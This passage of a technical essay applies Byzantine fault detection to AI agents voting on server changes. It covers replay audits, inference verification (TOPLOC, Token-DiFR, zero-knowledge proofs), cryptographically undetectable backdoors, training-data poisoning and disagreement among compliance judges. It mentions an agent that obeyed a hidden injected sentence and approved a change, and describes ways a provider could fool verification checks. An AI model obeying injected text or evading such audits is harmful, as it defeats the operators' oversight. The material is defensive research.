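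The proof for ambiguous faults is similar. It compares a run in which one of the suspects is faulty with a run in which all the suspects are honest and some other node is faulty. If K receives 23 and suspects only D, the faulty node may be F. Adding F and H to the suspects turns the ambiguous fault into a commission fault, which a detector can handle.

Haeberlen and Kuznetsov construct working detectors for omission and commission faults. They calculate the detectors' overhead as the largest number of messages that honest nodes must send for each message of the original algorithm.

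To prove a commission fault, some honest node has to receive two contradictory messages, such as conflicting votes. The way to ensure this with the fewest messages is to copy every message to the same f + 1 nodes, at least one of which must be honest. With the original delivery, this makes f + 2 messages. Omission faults require more messages because a message that reaches an observer may still not reach the recipient. As Haeberlen and Kuznetsov explain in the longer version of their paper, each of the f + 1 observers has to get the message from the sender, forward it to the recipient, and receive confirmation. The total is 1 + 3(f + 1) = 3f + 4 messages.

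One can also require agreement, meaning that all honest nodes end up accusing the same nodes. For commission faults this does not raise the cost, since a proof remains valid and its finder can send it to everybody once. A suspicion of omission, by contrast, collapses if the missing message turns up, and then all the honest nodes have to learn about that too. If more than about half of the nodes may be faulty, the cost rises to (N − 1)². For seven nodes, up to four of them faulty, the costs are:

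| Fault class | Without agreement | With agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | f + 2 = 6 | f + 2 = 6 |
| Omission | 3f + 4 = 16 | (N − 1)² = 36 |

A seven-node PBFT group can mask only two faulty nodes, so detection still works long after masking has failed.

### PeerReview

Two years before this theory appeared, Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, had built a practical detector. It works as follows:

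1. Each node logs every message it sends or receives, along with its other inputs and outputs. Each log entry has a fingerprint that also covers all earlier entries. The node signs the latest fingerprint and attaches it to every message, which commits the node to its entire log up to that point. The recipient returns a signed receipt.
2. Each node has a set of witnesses, which are other nodes that check its log. Nodes that receive signed fingerprints forward them to the sender's witnesses. If a node keeps one log to show A and another to show B, its signed fingerprints will not fit into a single log, and this is proof of a fault.
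3. From time to time, a witness requests the latest log entries. It starts a copy of the node's program from a saved state, feeds it the logged inputs, and compares its outputs with the logged ones. Because the program has to be deterministic, an honest node's outputs always match.
4. If the outputs differ, the witness publishes the log entries and the signed fingerprint. Any other node can repeat the replay, so nobody has to trust the witness.
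5. If a node ignores a message or a request for its log, the others suspect it and can refuse to deal with it until it responds.

The program in step 3 is a reference implementation, so its output counts as the node's correct behavior. Developers therefore do not have to write a separate formal specification, which is hard to produce and maintain for a complex system. But in their earlier paper, Haeberlen and colleagues call the detector's output reliable "if, and only if" the checking node has a valid copy of this program. PeerReview also requires that, for every node, either the node or at least one of its witnesses is honest.

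A mismatch can come from a bug in the official program rather than from tampering. When Haeberlen and colleagues ran PeerReview on an existing email system, it exposed several bugs that depended on the exact timing of events, and the system's developers confirmed them. Such a bug typically occurs in the original run or the replay, but not both, so a node running the unaltered program can look faulty.

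One of the three test applications was the email system ePOST, which stores messages on its users' own computers. In one test, three faulty nodes held all the working copies of a stored object and replied that it did not exist. PeerReview exposed them after their first false reply, and the system restored the object from an archive. In a test using a day's traffic from a real deployment with 25 users, having five witnesses per node raised the average network traffic from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second. Each node's log grew by 14.4 megabytes an hour.

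Another application distributed video to 100 clients, which were supposed to forward it to one another. When one client refused to forward anything, the others stopped sending it video. A client that forwarded video only when its witnesses demanded it still received most of the video on time, but had to send more data than if it had cooperated.

The third application was a group of network file servers. The experimenters had to change 467 lines of the Linux kernel to make the file system deterministic. Signing and checking messages raised the average time for an empty request from 0.08 to 1.6 milliseconds, which is noticeable on a local network but not over the internet. With two witnesses per server, each server had to repeat the work of two others, and its maximum throughput fell to about a third. Postponing the audits to quiet periods restored almost all of the throughput during short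 bursts.

Guaranteed detection uses a lot of bandwidth in large systems because the traffic per node grows with the square of the number of nodes. Haeberlen and colleagues estimate that ePOST could grow to about 130 nodes on home internet connections if up to 10% were faulty. It could exceed 10,000 nodes if the operators accepted a one-in-a-million chance that some node has only faulty witnesses and the same chance that a given fault goes undetected.

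### Proving compliance without showing the data

PeerReview's witnesses can read everything in a log, so Haeberlen and colleagues advise developers to leave out any part of the system that handles secret keys or private data. *How to Play Any Mental Game* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1987) describes a procedure that avoids this problem. The procedure, now known as a compiler, converts a protocol that is secure only if everyone follows it into one that remains secure when some participants do not.

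Each node begins by committing to its private input. A commitment is a published value that hides the input but prevents the node from changing it later. The nodes also commit to the random numbers they will use, which the others help to choose so that nobody can pick convenient ones. From then on, each node attaches a zero-knowledge proof to every message. Such a proof convinces the others that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In this case, the statement is roughly:

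*There are an input and random numbers that match my commitments, and the protocol, run on them and on the messages I have received, produces exactly this message.*

If the proof fails, the others know that the node has deviated, although they never see its data. *How to Solve any Multi-Party Protocol Problem*, a summary of the result, gives two versions. If a majority of participants are honest, the computation succeeds whatever the rest do. Otherwise, dishonest participants can stop the computation, but the others will detect them. The original construction is slow because it translates every statement into a standard hard problem before proving it, so it is useful mainly for showing that this is possible.

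The compiler removes the need for a witness to replay the log, but it still requires a program. The statement a node proves refers to the protocol, so without a rule that determines the next message, the node would have no statement to prove.

### False inputs

Neither a replay nor a zero-knowledge proof can establish that a node reported its own input truthfully. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. If the station's log lists a gale as the input, the replay will produce the same report and the station will pass the audit. With the compiler, the station commits to a gale as its input and then proves that it processed that input correctly.

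In the addition example, F's terminal might supply a 5, but F sends a 6. H sends 7, and D correctly reports 13. The fault is non-observable because, even if D, H and K are all honest and share every message they have, the evidence fits a run in which F's input was 6.

The methods at least force the node to stick to one false value. Additional evidence can expose some false inputs. Haeberlen and colleagues suggest comparing the weather station's readings with those of nearby stations or with a satellite image, but somebody then has to specify how much two stations' readings may differ before one counts as faulty. Alternatively, the wind sensor could sign its readings so that a node could not alter them unnoticed, although a broken sensor would sign false readings too.

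Sometimes changing the specification is enough to make the same behavior a detectable fault. Haeberlen and colleagues describe a shared storage system in which users declare how much disk space they will contribute. If the protocol allows a declaration of zero, a user can take space and give none without committing a fault, but if it sets a minimum, PeerReview can expose anyone who refuses to store that much.

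### When a node stays silent

A node can withhold its votes while still sending "I am alive" messages. An ordinary crash detector will miss this because it accepts any message as a sign of life. *Muteness Failure Detectors* (Doudou, Garbinato and colleagues, 1999) therefore introduces a detector that monitors the consensus algorithm's own messages. The paper shows that with this detector and a simple modification, a consensus algorithm designed for crashes can also cope with mute nodes. The detector must recognize which messages belong to the algorithm, or it cannot tell a missing vote from one that was never due. Haeberlen and colleagues point out that another early family of Byzantine fault detectors also assumed that nodes know when to expect messages from one another.

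Even a good muteness detector produces only suspicion, because the missing message may still be on its way. *Accountable Liveness* (Lewis-Pye, Neu and colleagues, 2025) examines when silence can count as proof. Liveness means that the system keeps processing transactions, and the paper uses a stricter version that sets a deadline for each transaction.

In their protocol, nodes that see no progress in a round blame the nodes they hold responsible. When the network delivers messages on time, no honest node blames another honest node, so if most nodes are honest, no honest node is blamed by a majority in that round. If the network is on time in more than half of the rounds, any node that a majority blames in more than half of the rounds must be Byzantine, because at least one of those rounds was on time. Lewis-Pye and colleagues refine this rule so that it identifies a culprit with high probability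 after a long enough stall.

They also prove that, for protocols with the standard guarantees, this kind of proof is possible only if the network is unreliable less than half of the time and fewer than half of the nodes are Byzantine. Proofs of conflicting decisions need neither condition and can work even if all but two nodes are Byzantine. A blockchain could use a proof of deliberate silence to confiscate the responsible nodes' deposits. But *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the consensus protocol Tendermint, notes that the limits are stated in numbers of nodes, not voting power, so they apply directly only if all nodes have equal votes.

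### Disagreements that identify the culprits

Accountable consensus protocols supply proof of misbehavior when honest nodes reach different decisions. *As easy as ABC* (Civit, Gilbert and colleagues) defines a proof of culpability as a set of messages signed by one node, which could not have sent them all in any run where it followed the protocol. This definition restricts the idea of a commission fault to a single node's messages.

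One method adds a confirmation step to an existing consensus protocol. Once a node reaches a provisional decision, it signs a confirmation and sends it to all nodes. It finalizes the decision only after it has matching confirmations from N − f nodes.

With N = 7 and f = 2, a node needs five signed confirmations to finalize a value. Suppose that more than two nodes are Byzantine, and that one honest node finalizes A while another finalizes B. Each has five signed confirmations, and at least three nodes signed in both sets. No honest node signs both A and B, so the two sets together prove that these nodes are Byzantine. In general, the overlap identifies at least N − 2f Byzantine nodes after a disagreement. PBFT's safety proof relies on the same overlap.

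The method adds two rounds of communication in normal operation. After a disagreement, the honest nodes exchange on the order of N³ messages. Civit and colleagues prove that no protocol can improve on this rate when f grows in proportion to N. However, if too many nodes are Byzantine, they may prevent any decision instead of causing two conflicting ones, and the method then provides no proof.

It also does not ensure that the honest nodes agree on whom to expel. *Beyond Optimal Fault Tolerance* (2025) adds a recovery procedure to reach this agreement, after which the protocol restarts with a smaller group.

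In the lecture slides *Crime & Punishment in Distributed Algorithms*, Civit states that only commission faults can cause such disagreements and that only they are detectable. The second claim seems to contradict Haeberlen and Kuznetsov, who construct a detector for omission faults as well. The claims differ because Civit requires a proof that nobody can refute, while Haeberlen and Kuznetsov also accept a permanent suspicion as evidence.

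Accountable consensus needs a much smaller specification than PeerReview. PeerReview replays the whole program, while the confirmation step relies on a single rule, that no node may confirm two different values. Proof that a node broke this rule is valid regardless of how the node arrived at either value. The rule would work just as well for language-model agents, provided ordinary software controls their signing keys or the agents can be held responsible for signing twice.

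### Without the reference program

In the addition example, fewer deviations can be proved as the specification shrinks. If the protocol no longer limits the numbers to 10, a report of 23 doesn't by itself prove a fault, because F and H may have sent 11 and 12. F and H can still expose D if they have D's signed receipts for 5 and 7. If the protocol keeps the limit but no longer tells D to add the numbers, D can report anything, but F still commits a commission fault if it sends a signed 12. If the protocol requires only that each node send some number, a node can still commit an omission fault by sending nothing, but no number it sends can be wrong.

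Without that last rule, all four classes disappear, even the non-observable faults, because a hidden fault is still a departure from some rule. The signed logs would still prove who sent which message, but none of those messages would count as a fault.

The four agents that review server changes are between these extremes. Their voting software has a specification, so two conflicting signed votes are a commission fault and a vote that never arrives is an omission fault. PeerReview's logging rules would also apply, so a witness could expose an agent that kept two versions of its log. The reviews themselves have no reference program, except perhaps a copy of the model, which might approve the same request again. The log of the agent that obeyed the hidden sentence would contain both the sentence and the approval, but the witness would have no correct verdict to compare the approval with.

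## Model weights and written principles as specifications

The witness can use its copy of the model as the standard for reviews, as PeerReview uses a node's official program. The agent then behaves correctly if its output matches what the model produces from the same input. A model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, determine its computation much as a program would. Alternatively, the standard can be a set of written principles for the agent, with a judge deciding whether each output complies with them. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish such principles for their models.

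A model's weights can specify correct behavior exactly, but the model's own mistakes then count as correct. Those mistakes can count as faults under written principles, but readers disagree about what the principles require.

### Why the same request gets different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A sampler then picks a token at random, favoring those with high scores, and a setting called the temperature controls how much chance matters. Two honest copies of a model will therefore usually write different texts. The nodes can easily fix this by sharing a seed, the starting number that determines the sequence of random numbers the sampler uses. They can also set the temperature to zero, which makes the sampler always take the highest-scoring token.

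A model can give different answers to the same request even at temperature zero. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City", and more differences followed. The most common text appeared 78 times, so two replies drawn at random match less than 8% of the time. Sieve, which needs three matching replies out of five, would drop the operation more than nine times in ten, even though every node is honest and runs the same model.

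The differences come from rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because each 4 disappears in the rounding, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. The order depends on the batch size, the number of requests that the server handles together, because the software splits its sums differently for batches of different sizes. The server would give the same answers to exactly the same batch, but a user cannot control how many other people are sending requests. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the order in a language model's usual computation does not depend on which parallel processor finishes first, although people often explain the differences that way.

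Most of these rounding errors are harmless. They matter when two tokens have almost equal scores, because a tiny error can then change which one the model outputs, and that token becomes part of the input for every later token.

### Making the outputs identical

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant routines so that they add numbers in the same order for every batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test, the deterministic version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a popular program for serving models, built on this work. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that vLLM, a rival program, has adopted the approach too. The LLM-42 system runs the fast, variable computation first, then replays blocks of tokens in a fixed arrangement, releases those that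 match, and rolls back when they don't.

Special routines may not be necessary. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran unmodified serving software and got bit-for-bit identical results whenever the type of processor, the software versions, the number format, the division of work among processors and the batch size were the same. The exceptions were some routines that contained a race condition, all for models with weights compressed to integers. Cankaya also wrote an emulator that runs on an ordinary computer and predicts every bit of the computation on several types of Nvidia processor. Most of the conditions stay fixed while a server runs, so a provider would have to record only one additional number per step, the batch size, for a check to give a definite pass or fail.

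Exact matching restores the deterministic program that state machine replication requires. However, the nodes all have to run the same model with compatible arithmetic, so a request that produces a bad answer on one node produces it on all of them. The group could instead use seven different models and have witnesses check each model's output against its own weights. These checks would work, but the models' answers would no longer have to match, so comparing them would not reveal which were wrong.

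The weights are only part of this specification. An agent's output also depends on the instructions it received, the conversation so far, any stored memory and the results of its tools, so a witness needs all of these to replay a run. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, argue that language models carry nothing over from one request to the next unless somebody puts it back into the prompt, which makes it hard to say whether two runs belong to the same agent. For a replay, the practical answer is to define the node by the complete record of its inputs rather than by its name.

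### Checking within a tolerance

Providers use many kinds of hardware and often modify their software, so exact replay isn't always possible. *IMMACULATE* (2026), an auditing method, starts from the observation that a language model has no well-defined correct execution. It uses an idealized run with full-precision arithmetic as its reference and measures how far the actual run differs from it.

*TOPLOC* (2025) has the provider save fingerprints of the model's internal numbers, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A verifier repeats the computation and checks whether its own numbers are close enough. In the paper's tests, this detected every unauthorized change of model, prompt or precision without a false alarm. But *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that TOPLOC's single threshold misses smaller changes, such as compressed weights. It also notes that a fingerprint shows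 only that the model would produce these internal numbers when reading this text. A provider could write any text, run the model over it and submit perfect fingerprints.

Their own main method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of tokens:

1. The provider and the verifier agree on a specification that covers the weights, the number format, the temperature, the other sampling rules and the seed.
2. For each token i in the vocabulary, the provider's sampler computes ℓ(i) + T × g(i), where ℓ(i) is the model's score, T is the temperature and g(i) is a random number derived from the seed. It selects the token with the highest total.
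3. The verifier feeds the prompt and the provider's whole answer into its own copy of the model. This gives it the scores for every position in one pass, which is much faster than writing the answer again. Because the verifier always continues from the provider's text, one early difference doesn't throw off everything after it.
4. At each position, the verifier adds the same random numbers and finds the token t̂ that it would have chosen. It compares this with the provider's token t* by computing the gap
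   δ = [ℓ(t̂) + T × g(t̂)] − [ℓ(t*) + T × g(t*)].
5. The verifier caps very large gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold. It sets the threshold beforehand, using honest runs on acceptable hardware.

Suppose that the verifier's totals are 7.31 for "approve", 7.29 for "reject" and 3.10 for "postpone". The gap is zero if the provider wrote "approve", 0.02 if it wrote "reject" and 4.21 if it wrote "postpone". Rounding could explain a gap of 0.02, but hardly one of 4.21.

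In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched between honest providers and verifiers. The table shows the results for a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the hardest of the three models to check. Each figure is the probability that a randomly chosen batch from a misconfigured provider looks worse than a randomly chosen honest batch, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. "8-bit cache" means the provider stores intermediate results less precisely than agreed.

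| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1, not 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.769 |

These figures average over all thresholds, including some that would flag many honest providers. When only thresholds with at most 1% false alarms count, the result is 0.977 for 4-bit weights at 300 tokens and 0.587 for the 8-bit cache. Under the same limit, the small temperature change is undetectable even with 10,000 tokens. If the verifier uses the same type of processor and the same software as the provider, a few thousand tokens are enough to detect all these changes. A variant that compares internal numbers can detect 4-bit weights from two tokens, but it doesn't check the sampling.

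The shared seed also makes cheating harder. A simpler test measures how probable the provider's tokens are under the model, on average. Karvonen and colleagues defeated that test by running a compressed model and adjusting its temperature until the average matched the expected value. Token-DiFR still detected the substitution, because the seed leaves very few acceptable tokens at each step.

Someone still has to decide which differences to tolerate. One honest implementation of the Qwen model produced differences about as large as those from the 8-bit cache. Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main baseline and wrote that the user must decide whether such differences are acceptable. They also tested five companies that sell access to the same Llama model. Two of the companies with high scores were using an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explained much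 of the difference. They may have run the right weights correctly under a different specification.

A voting group has a further difficulty because it needs to check individual decisions. A review may be 1,000 tokens long, with the verdict in only one of them. If a node runs the model faithfully and then changes "reject" to "approve", it alters 0.1% of the text, and an average over the whole batch could easily hide the change. The verifier could check the verdict token separately. But unless it replays the computation exactly, it can't distinguish tampering from honest rounding differences when the model's scores for the two verdicts are nearly equal, because either could have changed the verdict.

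### What a passed check certifies

The verifier in these schemes needs the weights, which many companies keep secret. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for AI services, covers only one method that a customer can use without the provider's help. The method compares a sample of the service's answers with a sample from the reference weights, and it detected a range of distortions with a median probability of 77.4%. Without the weights, it cannot confirm the model's identity and can only show whether the service has changed since an earlier sample.

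A zero-knowledge proof lets the provider be checked without revealing its weights. In *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), the provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, the hidden instructions and the sampling rule. After answering a request, it proves that randomly selected pieces of the computation are consistent with that commitment. At the default settings, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every response and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch wholesale cheating, such as sending a request to a cheaper model, which makes every piece wrong. Lowering the limit from a half to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the work needed for the proof more than sixfold.

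The proof shows that the provider has a valid computation leading to this answer, but not which machine ran it or when. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which describes another sampling method, likewise notes that a proof about a standardized replay is not evidence that the original computation took place.

Even an exact check of every token would establish only that the output came from this model and these inputs, so the agent that obeyed the hidden sentence would pass. Like PeerReview, the check doesn't detect false inputs, and Song explicitly excludes the truth of tool outputs from the guarantee. Under this standard, a node is Byzantine if it runs something other than the agreed model, and the theorems about f apply to such nodes. This helps against a provider that saves money by using a cheaper model or an attacker who replaces the software, but it doesn't limit how many nodes can be wrong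 about the backup job.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Testing a model thoroughly once and then relying on fidelity can fail, because random tests can miss rare failures and somebody may have planted a failure where tests will not find it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can turn a rejection into an approval by slightly altering the application, for instance by changing the last digits of the amount.

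The definition involves three procedures. The honest one, Train, produces a classifier h whose output is +1 or −1. The dishonest one, Backdoor, produces a classifier h̃ and a key. The third, Activate, uses the key to turn any input x into a nearby input x′ with the opposite result:

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from h noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means the running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. Goldwasser and colleagues prove two theorems, which differ in what the tester may see.

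The first theorem covers every training procedure, but it assumes that the tester can only send inputs and observe outputs. It also assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. The company adds a component to the classifier that reads one part of the input as a message and another part as a digital signature. If the signature is valid, the component changes the output. Finding an input that triggers the component would require forging a signature, so even a tester who reads the weights cannot find one, but they may notice that the component is there.

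In the second theorem, the tester sees all the weights and the training data and still cannot tell the two classifiers apart. The theorem covers Random Fourier Features, a method that uses a network with one hidden layer. The weights of that layer are random, and training sets only the output layer. The company follows the prescribed procedure on the prescribed data, but draws the random weights from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and telling this distribution from the ordinary one is at least as hard as solving those problems. But Activate adds the key to the input, so anyone who sees both an original input and its altered version can subtract one from the other and recover the key.

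The second theorem doesn't apply to current language models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the theorem requires weights from a known random distribution, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of a pre-trained model's weights. A later extension covers language models but relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic tool that is still impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) covers networks with more than one hidden layer and aims for a stronger guarantee that would hold however much computing power the tester has.

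If the weights are the specification, a voting group whose nodes all run a backdoored model has no Byzantine nodes. Every node follows its weights exactly and passes every replay, but whoever holds the backdoor key can change all the votes at once.

Checking that the company trained the model as agreed would help only if the check covers the random numbers. The client could supply them, or several servers could generate them together, as the nodes do in Zhao's card game. This works when the client has specified the training procedure and is only renting computers. It is much harder when the client is also paying for the company's expertise and so cannot specify the procedure.

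Two later papers describe ways to limit what an attacker can achieve. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that one can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Its example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³), so after many repetitions with new values of u, the most common answer is almost certainly right. An attacker who has corrupted the answer for one particular pair x and y gains little, because the program hardly ever receives that pair.

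The paper extends this to models whose correct answers lie close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain other mathematical forms. This assumption about the correct answers amounts to a partial specification of results, though the paper assumes nothing about the model itself. Nobody knows a comparable formula for whether a server change is safe.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can only add mislabeled examples to the training data. Training teaches the model the attacker's trigger rule from these examples, so a defender with an equal number of labeled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the model. In tests on four language models, the attack and the defense succeeded or failed together. But the defender must first obtain examples of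 triggers, and the result covers reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It also does not apply to the 2022 constructions, which work through the random numbers or the weights themselves.

### Principles that need interpretation

The bank would call the bought approval wrong because it breaks the bank's lending policy, even if the model's weights produce it. A written document can state such a policy. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways and reserves firm rules for some high-stakes cases. OpenAI's Model Spec combines specific rules with broad principles such as "assume best intentions" and "don't have an agenda".

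Written principles rely on judgment because no one can foresee every request. A rule that a simple program could check, such as "never approve write access to the production database", would also block changes that keep the company running. "Approve changes that are safe and necessary" avoids this problem, but someone then has to judge each change, and two careful readers may disagree.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, measured how often this happens. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. One request was for a paragraph, with no caveats, promising a company's board that moving to the cloud will save exactly half of its IT costs. Removing near-duplicates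 left more than 300,000 scenarios.

Twelve leading models of the time answered each request. Another model then rated each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favored each value. At least two models differed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000.

For the question of compliance, Zhang and colleagues used the five OpenAI models among the twelve, since OpenAI intends all of them to follow its Model Spec. Three models from different companies served as judges. Each received the whole document, a request and an answer, and had to decide whether the answer complied. An answer failed if at least two judges considered it non-compliant or ambiguous. Each column of the table covers 1,000 scenarios:

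| | Random scenarios | All twelve models disagree strongly | The five OpenAI models disagree strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five answers pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

Some of the cases in which all five fail point to contradictions in the document. For example, if a request for risky information could come from a genuine researcher, answering may breach the safety rules, while refusing breaches "assume best intentions". If no response complies, every node is faulty whatever it does, and a limit of f faulty nodes is useless.

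The document can also be too permissive. When a user asked how to build a weapon for self-defense, all five models refused. Only some suggested other ways to stay safe, yet all five answers passed. A group of honest nodes could therefore give quite different answers and have no rule for choosing among them.

### How far the judges agree

Of the three judges, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of 5,000 answers, o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5%. Agreement between pairs of judges ranged from 67.5% of the answers for Claude and o3 to 76.8% for o3 and Gemini.

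Part of this agreement is luck. The average across the three pairs is 72.3%, but judges who flagged answers at random at the same overall rate would agree 52% of the time. A standard measure, Fleiss' kappa, corrects for this:

(0.723 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42

The judges thus cover 42% of the distance between chance and perfect agreement.

Most of the disagreements Zhang and colleagues examined came from different readings of the document, not from oversights. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the answer because everything in it was true, while another rejected it as inaccurate because it left out two well-established theories. No judge was consistently the strictest, so adjusting each judge's threshold would not correct for the differences.

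The scenarios were designed to force hard choices, so they exaggerate the problem for ordinary work. The judges also date from 2025, but newer models are not necessarily better at every kind of judgment. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With only 92 pairs, a lead of ten percentage points over guessing is about two standard errors. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. Choosing between proposals is a different task from checking compliance, but neither has an exact standard, and even the human figure for choosing proposals is well short of complete agreement.

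### Counting faulty nodes with an unreliable judge

Suppose that a judge reviews the answers of seven nodes in a group that tolerates two Byzantine ones. All seven have complied with the principles, but the judge wrongly flags each compliant answer with some fixed probability, independently of the others. The table shows how often it would report more than two faulty nodes, although there are none:

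| False-alarm rate | Average number of nodes flagged | Chance that more than two are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.35 | 0.4% |
| 10% | 0.7 | 2.6% |
| 20% | 1.4 | 14.8% |
| 30% | 2.1 | 35.3% |

The false-alarm rates in the experiment are unknown because there was no independent record of the correct verdicts. However, Claude and o3 gave opposite verdicts on 32.5% of the answers. If each answer had a correct verdict, one of the two was wrong every time they differed, so at least one of them was wrong on 16% or more of all the answers. Those errors could be false alarms or missed violations.

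Missed violations make the count of faulty nodes even less reliable. A judge that wrongly flags 20% of correct nodes and misses 20% of faulty ones will flag exactly three nodes with probability 33% when two are faulty and 38% when three are. The group can tolerate two faulty nodes but not three, and a report of three flagged nodes hardly helps to tell these cases apart.

Acting on the flags would do more damage. If 5% of answers contain real violations, this judge flags 23% of all answers, and only about one flag in six is justified. A group that expelled a node after a single flag would expel 89% of its honest nodes within ten decisions, which would violate Haeberlen and Kuznetsov's requirement that a detector never permanently accuse an honest node.

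Several judges could vote on each answer. If three judges each wrongly flag 20% of compliant answers, and their errors are independent, a majority wrongly flags 10.4%. But models trained on similar texts may well misread a principle in the same way, and then voting helps less. The judges are also learned policies, so a guarantee that depends on most of them being right needs some way to count the faulty ones.

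### Guarantees for clear cases

A group arguably doesn't need to agree on everything. All five OpenAI models passed in 76.1% of the random scenarios, even though the requests were meant to be difficult. Some of those passes may reflect a permissive document, but many of the cases were presumably clear. Operators could count only clear violations as faults and leave the remaining cases outside the guarantee.

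Suppose seven nodes vote on server changes, and a change needs five votes to pass. The operators list some changes that every node must reject, such as deleting the only backup, and others that every node must approve, such as renewing an expired security certificate. Suppose also that at most two nodes break these rules on any one request. A change that must be rejected then gets at most two votes and fails, while one that must be approved gets at least five and passes. This holds no matter how much the nodes disagree about everything else.

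A system can also count only clear violations as faults, for example by requiring all three judges to flag an answer. If the judges' errors are independent, this reduces false alarms from 20% with one judge to 0.8%, but it also reduces the share of real violations caught from 80% to 51%. That may be acceptable for deciding which nodes to expel, since a node that keeps breaking the rules will eventually be caught, but it is much less acceptable for deciding whether to carry out an irreversible change.

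An attacker can also use this division of cases to choose a request. A request to delete the only backup would fail, so the attacker asks for something that is on neither list. For example, the attacker might request write access for a backup job. Whether that is safe depends on what the job does with the access, which the nodes have to find out for themselves.

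## When agents keep the voting rules and approve a wrong decision

If five of the seven nodes investigate the backup job and wrongly conclude that it is safe, the change passes. None of them has broken a voting rule or violated either of the operators' lists, so the number of faulty nodes is zero. He and Yu call this the honest quorum problem. In their example, an operator asks to give a service account write access to a production system it could previously only read. The validators (their term for voting nodes) all receive the same request and evidence, sign one vote each and answer on time. A quorum approves, and the change breaches a boundary that was supposed to isolate the system's controls.

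He and Yu propose leaving such mistakes out of f and setting separate limits for them. Both work at OpenKedge, which develops systems for controlling what AI agents may change in cloud infrastructure, so they have an interest in the approach.

Here, an epistemic fault means a wrong judgment by a validator that follows the protocol. The validator may approve a bad change, reject a good one, or abstain when the group needs its vote. A bad change can pass if many validators make the same mistake and approve it. When validators make different mistakes, no bad change gets enough votes, but good changes may fail too.

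### Agreement, semantic validity and execution safety

Let V(x, s) equal 1 if change x is right in situation s by the application's own standard, and 0 if it is wrong. A change passes when it has a certificate, meaning signed approvals from q validators. He and Yu distinguish three properties:

- **Agreement:** honest nodes never accept conflicting certificates for the same decision.
- **Semantic validity:** every change that gets a certificate has V(x, s) = 1.
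- **Execution safety:** carrying out the change preserves what the operators care about, for example that they can always restore the database.

A group can have agreement without semantic validity, as when every node records the same wrong approval. It can also have semantic validity without execution safety. For example, if the standard V requires only that a backup exist before anyone deletes a table, a deletion can meet it even if the backup is unreadable. Semantic validity guarantees execution safety only if V covers everything the operators want to protect.

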